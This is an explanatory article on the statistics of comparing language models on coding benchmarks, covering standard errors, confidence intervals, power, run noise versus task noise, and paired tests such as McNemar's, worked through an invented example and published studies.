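# How many tasks, mutants and runs it takes to compare language models on code

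## What is being compared, and the statistics it needs

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of checking the answers. Developers, researchers and buyers use these benchmarks to rank large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually by the share of problems each model solves. Like any measurement, that share has some error. Other experimental sciences have long had methods for stating the size of such an error and planning around it, but language-model evaluation adopted them late and unevenly.

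As a running example, suppose model A solves 63 of 100 coding tasks and model B solves 58 of the same 100. Is this enough to conclude that A is better at coding?

The two totals do not settle whether A is better than B. On a second run of the same tasks, A might score 63 again or it might score 57. A different, equally sensible set of a hundred tasks might have suited B. The hundred tasks might also be twenty problems in five versions each, which would make the test much smaller than it looks. The same totals could arise if A solved everything B solved plus five more tasks, or if the two disagreed on 41 tasks and only A solved 23 of those. The checker may have accepted bad solutions. The publisher may have compared thirty models and shown the pair with the largest gap. Statistics can address most of these doubts, but not a faulty checker.

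### How a code benchmark works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which its maintainers accept or reject) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that fixed a reported problem, changed the project's tests and ran without errors. Each of the remaining 2,294 became one task, a pattern that later suites still follow.

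The model receives the text of the problem report and a copy of the codebase from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader, here a program, applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one test failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the reported problem. A median of 51 other tests check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. A patch scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, even if it is nearly correct. The pass rate is the average of these scores.

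A task consists of a request, an environment (the codebase and the software it needs to run) and a set of tests. An agent with network access can look up the real fix, so *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised suite of 642 tasks from Scale AI and Reflection AI, restricts network access and grades every patch again in a clean copy of the environment. The best agents resolve 99.4% of its tasks, all but about four. The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of a different suite.

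### Runs and mutants

A run is one independent attempt by a model at one task. The distinction between tasks and runs matters because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. One reason is that language models normally pick each next piece of text at random from weighted options. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, also lists the hardware and the environment as sources of variation.

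A model's results can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave each model three runs at 284 software-engineering tasks. The top system, GPT 5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 43.49% of its attempts on average but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. If it had either passed all three attempts or failed all three on every task, the two figures would be the same. Run noise here means this variation between attempts, and task noise means the variation from using these tasks rather than another equally good set.

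"Mutant" has two meanings in this field, and both turn up in comparisons of models.

A planted-fault mutant is a program that someone has broken on purpose. An evaluator can hand it to a model and ask for the fault, or can use it to check tests that the model has written. *SWE Atlas* does the checking. In its 90 test-writing tasks the grader runs the model's tests on the working code, then replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. The tests have to pass the first time and fail the second. (A model must also satisfy a checklist on how thorough its tests are, since even a fairly lazy test will notice that a function has stopped doing anything.)

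A rewritten-task mutant presents the same problem differently. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites benchmark tasks as the less detailed requests that real users type. All seven models in the study did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average, but the drops varied. MiniMax M3 fell from 34.1% to 30.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 53.9% to 45.9%. Rewording alone shrank the gap between those two models from 19.8 points to 15.8, a change nearly as large as A's lead over B in the invented example.

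Ten mutants of one program seldom provide as much information as ten separate tasks, but people are tempted to count them that way because mutants are easy to generate in large numbers.

### From a score to a margin of error

Most of the statistics in what follows rests on a few quantities, and the invented example is enough to work through all of them.

The mean is the average. If model A gets 1 for each task it solved and 0 for each it failed, the mean of its 100 scores is 0.63. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the scores are. For scores of 0 and 1 with mean *p*, a share *p* of the scores lies 1 − *p* above the mean and a share 1 − *p* lies *p* below it, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233 for A and 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244 for B, so we use 0.24 for both.

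The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. To give it a meaning here, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The quantity of interest is then the pass rate over that whole population. When draws are independent their variances add, so the total number of tasks solved out of 100 has a variance of 100 × 0.24 = 24. The square root of 24 is 4.9. A model with this pass rate will typically land about five tasks above or below its true level, by luck. Written for the pass rate directly:

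standard error = √(variance / number of tasks) = √(0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks. At the same pass rate, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a human-curated subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The variance of 0.24 is close to the maximum of 0.25, which occurs when a model solves half the tasks. The variance shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%.

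A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model A that gives 63 ± 9.6, or roughly 53% to 73%. The formula uses 1.96 because the averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% means that if someone repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true pass rate. The formula needs a reasonably large suite, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it below a few hundred tasks, though there are remedies for smaller suites.

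Readers of published charts should check what range the error bars show. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies draw error bars, they mostly show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the measurement is about twice as precise as it is.

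*SWE Atlas* gives 95% intervals: 43.49 ± 3.32 for its top system and 41.89 ± 3.31 for the runner-up, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. With margins that wide, a 1.6-point lead is too small to justify a ranking. Even these margins are probably too narrow for a claim about software engineering in general, because they treat 284 tasks with three runs each as 852 separate trials. Miller warns against this pooling, since three attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of three tasks.

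### Testing a difference

The variances add again when we subtract B's score from A's, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points. This calculation treats the models as if each had been tested on a different set of 100 tasks. Comparing them task by task on the same set usually lowers the standard error.

| Invented example, in points | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
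|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 63 | 58 | 5 |
| Standard error | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 95% interval | 53.4 to 72.6 | 48.4 to 67.6 | −8.6 to 18.6 |

The interval for the difference runs from B well ahead to A very far ahead. The data are consistent with two equal models and also with a 15-point advantage for A, so finding "no significant difference" does not show that the models are equal.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. Five points is 0.72 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.47, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large nearly half the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5% level when the p-value is below 0.05. A significant result where no difference exists is a false positive, and testing at the 5% level produces, on average, one for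 every twenty comparisons of equally good models.

A test can also miss a true difference, and its power is the probability that it finds one of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of people choosing between two dialogue systems. If 65% of all people prefer one of them, a sample of 100 people will give a significant result more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. Researchers often treat 80% power as the minimum for a study worth running.

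### The 2.8 rule

The detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test has that 80% chance of finding. It is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and is the sum of two distances.

The 1.96 limits false positives. If the models are equal, the observed difference follows a bell curve centered on zero, and only 5% of that curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, half on each side. An observed lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant.

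Now suppose that A really is better, by exactly 1.96 standard errors. The observed lead then scatters around the line itself and falls short of it half the time, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference has to sit some way beyond the line, far enough that four observed leads in five still clear it. On a bell curve 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true difference must therefore exceed the line by 0.84 standard errors:

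detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the difference.

Miller derives the general formula in an appendix by the same two steps. The multiplier of 2.8 comes from choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier becomes about 3.2.

With a standard error of 6.9 points, the invented test has a detectable difference of about 19 points, so it can reliably detect only large differences between models. If A's true advantage were five points, the test would come out significant about 11% of the time. The five-point advantage has to be an assumption because Card and colleagues advise against computing power from an experiment's observed result.

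The rare significant results would also mislead. A lead has to reach 14 tasks to be significant, so every significant result in A's favour would overstate a five-point advantage nearly threefold. About one significant result in thirty would favour B. Card and colleagues warn of both errors, and their warning applies to anyone who reads published leads, because a large gap on a small suite is more likely to be published than a small one.

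### How evaluation came to adopt these tools

These statistical methods predate their use on language models. Card and colleagues argued for attention to statistical power in 2020, using GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated the detectable difference for each test set and compared it with the improvements that papers had claimed. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the detectable difference was 1.62 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On SST-2, which is of similar size, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. On most of the larger sets, the average claimed improvement exceeded the detectable difference. They estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power, and suggested that the field consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 for such comparisons.

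Miller, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the wider statistical toolkit to language-model benchmarks in November 2024. He complained that the industry prints the highest score in bold without testing whether it differs from the next-highest, and he gave formulas for standard errors, comparisons and sample sizes. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains to a general audience that the aim is to measure a skill separately from the "luck of the draw" in the choice of questions.

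It is harder to say how common the habit is. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts annotate the 445 that qualified. They found that 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Arawjo, among others, repeats this figure as the share that ran any statistical test. But a paper that reported only a standard error would seem to count too, so the share that ran a test may be lower.

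The figure is good evidence that the research literature neglected uncertainty up to 2024, but weak evidence about coding leaderboards in 2026. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2024, so nearly all of them predate Miller's article. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and only 5.7% of the benchmarks it covers, about 25 papers, concerned code generation.

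There is no comparable count for the period since, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes adoption as uneven. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft of recommended practices for public comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. A month later, NIST's *New Report* presented further statistical methods and noted that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

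## The score on these tasks, or the ability behind it

A benchmark result that model A beats model B can mean two things. One is that A would have the higher average if both models attempted the tasks in this suite many times. The other is that A is better at tasks of this kind, including those outside the suite. Someone choosing a coding assistant usually wants to know the second, because their own bugs are not in the suite.

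Only run noise affects a claim about the score on these tasks, because another evaluation would use the same tasks. A claim about the ability behind the score is affected by both run noise and task noise.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the score on these tasks benchmark accuracy and the ability behind it generalized accuracy. They illustrate the distinction with 22 models and three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. They note that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This can happen because a claim about generalized accuracy covers more and so needs more evidence.

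The standard error formula given earlier applies to the second claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the other half. The model scores exactly 50% every time, so its score on that suite has no error. With 100 tasks, the formula still gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is correct only if the tasks are meant to represent others.

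### Splitting the variance in two

If we run both models once on a randomly chosen task and subtract B's score from A's, the result, *D*, is 1, 0 or −1. *D* will differ from A's true average lead because the task may suit A more or less than most tasks do, and because either model may have been lucky on that run.

Write *d* for the true difference on the task, meaning A's chance of passing it minus B's, and *δ* for the average of *d* over all tasks. Then

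*D* − *δ* = (*d* − *δ*) + (*D* − *d*).

The first bracket depends on the task and the second on luck. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of *D*. The cross-term vanishes, because on any given task the luck averages out to zero. What is left is the law of total variance:

Var(*D*) = Var(*d*) + E[Var(*D* | task)].

The total variance is the variance of the true difference across tasks plus the average variance between runs of the same task (E stands for an average, here over tasks). The two models' run-to-run variation is independent, so the second term is A's run variance plus B's.

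Now let each model make *K* runs at each of *N* tasks, and average everything. The variance of the measured lead becomes

[Var(*d*) + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / *K*] / *N*.

More tasks shrink both parts, but more runs shrink only the second. A thousand runs on the same 500 tasks will show very precisely how the models do on those tasks, but not whether another 500 would have suited B better. If the claim is only about the suite, Var(*d*) drops out of the formula.

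In the invented example, suppose that A and B each pass about 60% of their attempts. Each model solves 40% of the tasks every time, never solves another 20%, and passes each of the remaining 40% on half of its runs. A task that a model passes half the time has a run variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other tasks have none, so each model's run variance averages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The models mostly agree on which tasks are hard. On 84% of the tasks they have the same chance of passing. On the other 16% one of them is 50 points likelier to pass, A about as often as B, so the variance of the true difference is 0.16 × 0.5², or 0.04. With one run each, the total is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.24. (That is also the variance of a single model's score at this pass rate, a match that turns out to be common in real data.)

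On a suite of 500 tasks, the standard errors of A's lead are these:

| Invented example: runs per task by each model | Run part of variance | Task part of variance | Standard error, "on this suite" | Standard error, "on tasks of this kind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.9 points |

Whether the evaluator is making a claim about the suite or about tasks of this kind hardly matters with one run, but it does with five. If A leads by 2 points after five runs, the lead is 2.2 standard errors for the claim about the suite, which is significant at the 5% level, but only 1.6 for the claim about tasks of this kind, which is not significant.

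An average score does not show how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task. In BIG-Bench Hard, one of the three benchmarks in the NIST work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent from run to run on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their results varied more across table problems. Separating the two sources of variation takes at least two runs per task.

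### How large each part is on real benchmarks

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts across many benchmarks. Wang used millions of results on individual questions, from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, and compared every pair of models on each benchmark. A benchmark with results for 150 models has more than 11,000 pairs.

The run part is easy to estimate from how much a model's scores vary within a task. The task part is harder because a model's average score on a task still contains some run noise. That noise makes the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' averages too large. In the invented example, this variance would be 0.08 after five runs, twice the true value. Wang therefore subtracts the noise's contribution to the variance.

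He checked the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. He had 1,000 answers per problem from each model, so he could treat the result as the truth. With only five answers per problem and no correction, the estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

His main finding is that when two models face the same questions, the noise from runs usually exceeds the noise from tasks. Between different finished models on MATH500, the standard error from tasks was typically less than half the standard error from runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the standard error of a paired difference was about 4 points with one run per problem, and averaging over many runs reduced it to 1 or 2 points.

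The paper's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures for two suites of repository-level coding tasks, each with results from 150 models. The invented example, with one run each, is included for comparison.

| Standard errors in points, one run per task | Tasks | One model's score | Task part of it | Paired difference | Task part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
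| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Invented example | 500 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

These figures have to be squared before they are compared, because variances add. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks accounts for about two thirds of the variance of a single model's score, but only about 1% of the variance of the difference between two models' scores.

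The reversal happens because we subtract one model's score from the other's. Most of the task noise in a single score comes from how hard the tasks happen to be, and a hard task is usually hard for both models, so this noise cancels. Wang suggests that models agree so closely because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A's luck on a task is independent of B's, so the two run variances add instead of cancelling.

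Figures as low as 1% are probably too low for a comparison between rival products. Wang found a similarly small task part, about one sixth of the run part in standard errors, when he compared two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). The difficulty of each task will differ less between two such models than between models from different companies. If many of the 150 models in the table are related in this way, its task parts are too low for rivals. The table also treats SWE-bench tasks as independent, although many come from the same projects, and according to the website, correcting for this would widen the intervals. In the invented example, tasks account for a sixth of the variance, which is closer to the MATH500 result.

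Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from the programming-exercise site LeetCode. For the median model, task noise made up about three quarters of the variance of a one-run score. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. These results are consistent with Wang's coding figures, which also show task noise dominating the variance of single scores.

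Zhou and colleagues also set the temperature low, at 0.3. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next piece of text, and low temperature is the main exception to Wang's finding. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs, run noise was larger than task noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller explains that at low temperature, a model may always pass a question it used to pass 70% of the time and always fail one it used to pass 30% of the time. The variation between runs then becomes a fixed difference between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. But Wang found that even at low temperature, run noise stayed larger when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

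The other exceptions are smaller. Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving language models, gave more repeatable answers than Wang expected, so their task noise was higher. He suspects faulty settings. Two SWE-bench Verified entries from a system called SWE-Fixer had unusually low noise between them because they differed by a fixed filter rather than by a fresh attempt at each task.

Wang studied only benchmarks that score correctness. His finding covers pass rates on code, but applying it to honesty or refusal rates would be a guess, because the hard cases there may differ much more between two models.

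### Whether there is a population of tasks

The claim about tasks of this kind treats the suite as a sample, but nobody drew the tasks at random. SWE-bench chose 12 popular projects and kept every task that passed its filters. Miller himself describes the population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A critic can fairly ask what a standard error means when there was no random draw.

Zhou and colleagues concede much of this about their own work. They took the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems on one day in March 2026 and later dropped one because some responses were missing. They call this a census of a particular window of time and say that treating it as a random sample is an idealisation. They also report results for the fixed set.

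If a result applies only to the tasks tested, most readers have no use for it. People cite a coding benchmark to say something about coding, so they are generalising from these tasks to others and must allow for the possibility that this set happened to favour A. An interval without task noise sets that allowance to zero. Treating the tasks as a random sample is a crude model of how people build suites, but it gives a better estimate of the allowance needed.

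It also helps to define the population narrowly, as the tasks the same builders would have collected with the same procedure from other months or similar projects. The standard error then estimates how much A's lead might change if they rebuilt the suite. It does not cover a bank's private codebase in another language. For a buyer with such a codebase, the interval gives only the minimum uncertainty, and the buyer has to estimate the rest by judgement or from a trial on their own work.

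Sometimes only performance on the suite itself matters. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the aim is to know those answers. A company might likewise buy a coding agent only if the agent completes all 40 jobs in a fixed acceptance test. How the agent would have done on 40 other jobs is then irrelevant. Run noise still matters, since an agent that completes all 40 today may fail two tomorrow.

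If a model produced a correct proof that settled a famous open problem such as P versus NP (roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve), nobody would object to a sample size of one. But the proof would not make the model better at mathematics in general. In Wang's data, every pair of models is inconsistent enough that one may beat the other on two hard questions and then lose to it on two easy ones.

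Ye treats the fixed set of tasks as the proper target in more cases than Wang does, including reporting a score on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. Wang holds that on most benchmarks we care about the underlying ability, so task noise "must not be ignored". Both positions are defensible, but Ye's requires writers to limit their conclusions to the benchmark they used, which they seldom do.

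### Intervals that do not match the claim

Pooling repeated runs, so that 99 problems with five runs each become 495 trials, can give an interval that fits neither claim. Zhou and colleagues found that for the median model the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. It is too wide for the fixed problems because pooling counts lasting differences in difficulty as chance, and too narrow for new ones for the reason Miller gave against pooling. With intervals suited to new problems, and with the models compared on the same problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

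A second mistake is to run the whole suite several times and use the spread of the totals as the error. The tasks are the same each time, so the spread measures only run noise. A training curve, which plots a model's score on one suite during training, has the same limitation.

Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, for publishing intervals that leave out task noise. If he has read the intervals correctly, they support statements about Terminal-Bench's own tasks but are too narrow for statements about command-line work in general. How much the omission matters depends on whether the reader is judging one model's score or comparing two models. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out task noise would cut the standard error of one model's score from 2.2 points to about 1.3, but it would barely change the standard error of a paired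 difference.

Some coding papers say what their intervals cover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) limits one conclusion to "these five fixed tasks and no wider population". *CodeLift* (2026), which compares methods of training coding models, explains that its intervals come from resampling the tasks while the trained models and their eight attempts per task stay fixed. Each Qwen3 model was trained only once, so the intervals for those models also leave out the variation between training runs of the same method. Determining which method is better, rather than which of these trained models is better, would require several training runs of each method.

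## Comparing two models on the same tasks

The standard error of 6.9 points for A's lead would be right if A and B had each attempted a different hundred tasks. They attempted the same hundred, so we can subtract B's score from A's on every task and work with the hundred paired differences. A paired difference is 1 if only A solved the task, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both solved it or both failed. The average is still 5 points, but its standard error now depends on how far the two models' successes overlap. Suppose they overlap like this:

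| Invented example, 100 tasks | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 48 | 15 | 63 |
| A fails | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The squared difference is 1 on 25 tasks and 0 on the other 75, which averages 0.25. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.05², leaves a variance of 0.2475, so the standard error is √(0.2475 / 100), or 5.0 points. The 95% interval for A's lead narrows to between −4.8 and 14.8 points. The detectable difference drops from about 19 points to 14, so 100 tasks are still far too few to confirm a five-point lead.

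### Where the saving comes from

The variance of a paired difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The formula comes from averaging (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* over tasks, where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores on a task minus their own averages. The covariance is the average of *ab*, which is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals the share of tasks that both models solve minus the share they would both solve if their successes were unrelated. If A's and B's successes were unrelated, both models would solve 0.63 × 0.58, or 36.5%, of the tasks. They both solve 48%, so the covariance is 0.115 and the variance is 0.233 + 0.244 − 0.229 = 0.248, the same as before apart from rounding.

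The covariance is positive because mostly the same tasks are hard for both models. Luck does not add to it, because A's luck on a run does not affect B's. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents looked for security flaws in 265 code-review tasks. Every agent but one found at least 90% of the flaws that six or seven of the others found. When only one to three others found a flaw, the best four agents found about half of such flaws and the rest found between 5% and 19%.

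*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same agreement among 16 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. In a typical pair, the stronger entry solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved. If the successes had been spread randomly across the tasks, the figure would have been 77.4%.

Rescaling the covariance to run from −1 to 1 gives the correlation. When two models have equal variances, pairing cuts the variance of their difference by a share equal to the correlation. The correlation in the invented example is 0.48, so the variance falls by 48%, and 100 paired tasks are as precise as about 193 unpaired ones. (Miller works an example with a correlation of 0.5 and reports a saving of one third, but his own formula gives one half.)

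Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a similar amount on real models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions were needed to compare each of 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing needs no extra runs when both models have attempted the same tasks anyway. It would raise the error only if tasks that were easy for one model tended to be hard for the other.

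### McNemar's test

A and B got the same result on 75 of the 100 tasks, so those tasks give no reason to prefer either model. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the other 25. If the models are equally good, each of those 25 is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 25 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10 in either direction, which is 0.42.

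Nobody can work this out from the totals alone. All three of these invented results have A on 63 and B on 58:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 points | 0.06 |
| 15 | 10 | 5.0 points | 0.42 |
| 23 | 18 | 6.4 points | 0.53 |

Two models with equal totals can also disagree on many tasks. The top two entries that Liu and colleagues examined on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solve the same 378 tasks and fail the same 86, and each solves 18 that the other fails.

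*GameEngineBench* (2026), a suite of 110 coding tasks in a game engine, publishes these counts for every pair of configurations it tested. Claude Fable 5 at its "max" setting beat GPT-5.5 at "high" by 21 tasks to 8 (p = 0.024) and Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" by 21 to 5 (p = 0.003). GPT-5.5 at "high" beat GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" by 9 to 8 (p = 1). These p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. After correcting for all 55 comparisons, the paper counts all three pairs as ties.

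A quick check by hand is whether the lead in tasks exceeds about 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. With 25 disagreements, the threshold is 9.8 tasks. An odd number of disagreements always gives an odd lead, so A would need to win by 11, or 18 to 7.

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified have different results on a median of 61 tasks. With that many, one entry would need a lead of about 16 tasks for the difference to be significant, but the median lead is one task. Liu and colleagues ran the exact test on all 29 neighbouring pairs and found no significant differences; the lowest p-value was 0.545. On the original SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The larger suite helped, but the median lead there was also much larger, at 42 tasks.

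With the same invented proportions and 500 tasks, A wins 75 disagreements and B wins 50. The lead is still five points, but the paired standard error is now 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4. The exact p-value is 0.031. The older chi-square version of McNemar's test divides the square of the 25-task lead by the number of disagreements, which gives 25² / 125 = 5 and a p-value of 0.025. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the lead is significant at the 5% level only when the test is paired.

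The choice between the exact and chi-square versions seldom matters, but Kotawala found a case where it does. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by chi-square and 0.054 by the exact test. The result is best treated as borderline with either version. Computers can run the exact test at any of these sizes, so there is little reason to use anything else.

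Tasks on which the models agree don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the lead. If one model alone solves 15 tasks and the other alone solves 10, the lead is five percentage points on a hundred tasks and half a point on a thousand, with the same p-value. A report therefore needs both the lead and its interval.

This also means that dropping tasks which every model solves cannot make differences between models easier to detect. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty models on the 209 tasks that some of the top twenty solved and others failed. The range of scores widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the number of neighbouring pairs that differed significantly stayed at zero.

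### Pairing and repeated runs together

McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail from each model on each task. With repeated runs, the evaluator averages each model's runs within a task, takes the difference between the two averages, and uses the paired standard error of those differences. Five tasks with three repeats therefore give five pairs, not fifteen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* follows this rule in an experiment of that size. The lead was 2.41 standard errors, but with five pairs it had to reach 2.776 to be significant. Counting the repeats as fifteen pairs would have wrongly lowered that threshold to about 2.14.

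Pairing and repetition remove different parts of the noise, so they work much better together than alone. In the invented 500-task example, where each model passes about 60% of its attempts, the unpaired variance of a one-run difference is 0.48 per task. Of this, 0.24 comes from difficulty that the two models share, 0.04 from tasks that suit one model better than the other, and 0.20 from chance variation between runs. Pairing removes the shared difficulty, which lowers the total to 0.24. Without pairing, averaging five runs per task cuts the chance variation to 0.04 and the total to 0.32, while doing both lowers the total to 0.08.

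| Invented example, 500 tasks: detectable difference | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 8.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Paired | 6.1 points | 3.5 points |

With both, the variance falls from 0.48 to 0.08. An evaluator who used neither would need 3,000 tasks to match that precision.

Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval's 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them:

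| HumanEval | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

These leads would only just be significant. The detectable difference would be roughly 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last. Wang points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of about 7 points on each side. Two models with intervals that wide would have to be about 10 points apart for the gap to be significant, and many of the gaps in the report are smaller.

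Wang also analysed a SWE-bench Verified comparison between two models that had started training from the same checkpoint. One stayed ahead of the other throughout. In an unpaired analysis, the lead was indistinguishable from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant. With pairing and averaging over five successive checkpoints, it was 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss. Averaging would help less in comparisons between rival products, where task noise plays a larger part.

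### A rule of thumb for the paired error

Readers often have only two scores and the number of tasks. Wang's rule for this case is that when each model has one run per task, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the invented example, these are 5.0 and 4.9 points.

A lead is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 times the paired standard error. If that error equals model A's own standard error, readers can test the lead by checking whether model B's score falls outside A's published 95% interval. Two models can therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

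Wang's evidence for the rule comes from what he calls all-pairs comparison. He computes the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark and plots it against the accuracy of one of them, leaving out pairs where one model is clearly better. On most benchmarks, the points lie close to the curve the rule predicts. His figures for the two SWE-bench suites, given earlier, also roughly fit it, with the paired standard error slightly below that of a single score.

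Kotawala's leaderboard data also support the rule, which holds exactly when the correlation between two equally good models is 0.5. The median saving of 2.15 implies a correlation of about 0.53. In 2020, Card and colleagues found that the baseline's accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two models explained 97% of the variation in how often the models agreed on a language task.

Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose that both models have the same chance of passing any given task, and that this chance is close to 0 or 1 on most tasks and in between on a few. A particular family of bell- and U-shaped curves, the beta distributions, describes such chances. The member of that family with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the pass rate, fits the data well. It splits the variance of one model's score equally between tasks and runs. When we subtract one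 model's score from the other's, the two task halves cancel and the two run halves add up, which gives the variance of a single score again:

Var(*A* − *B*) ≈ ½*p*(1 − *p*) + ½*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*).

The rule underestimates the error on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing. Their results are then almost uncorrelated, so pairing barely reduces the error, which can be up to 1.4 times the rule's estimate.

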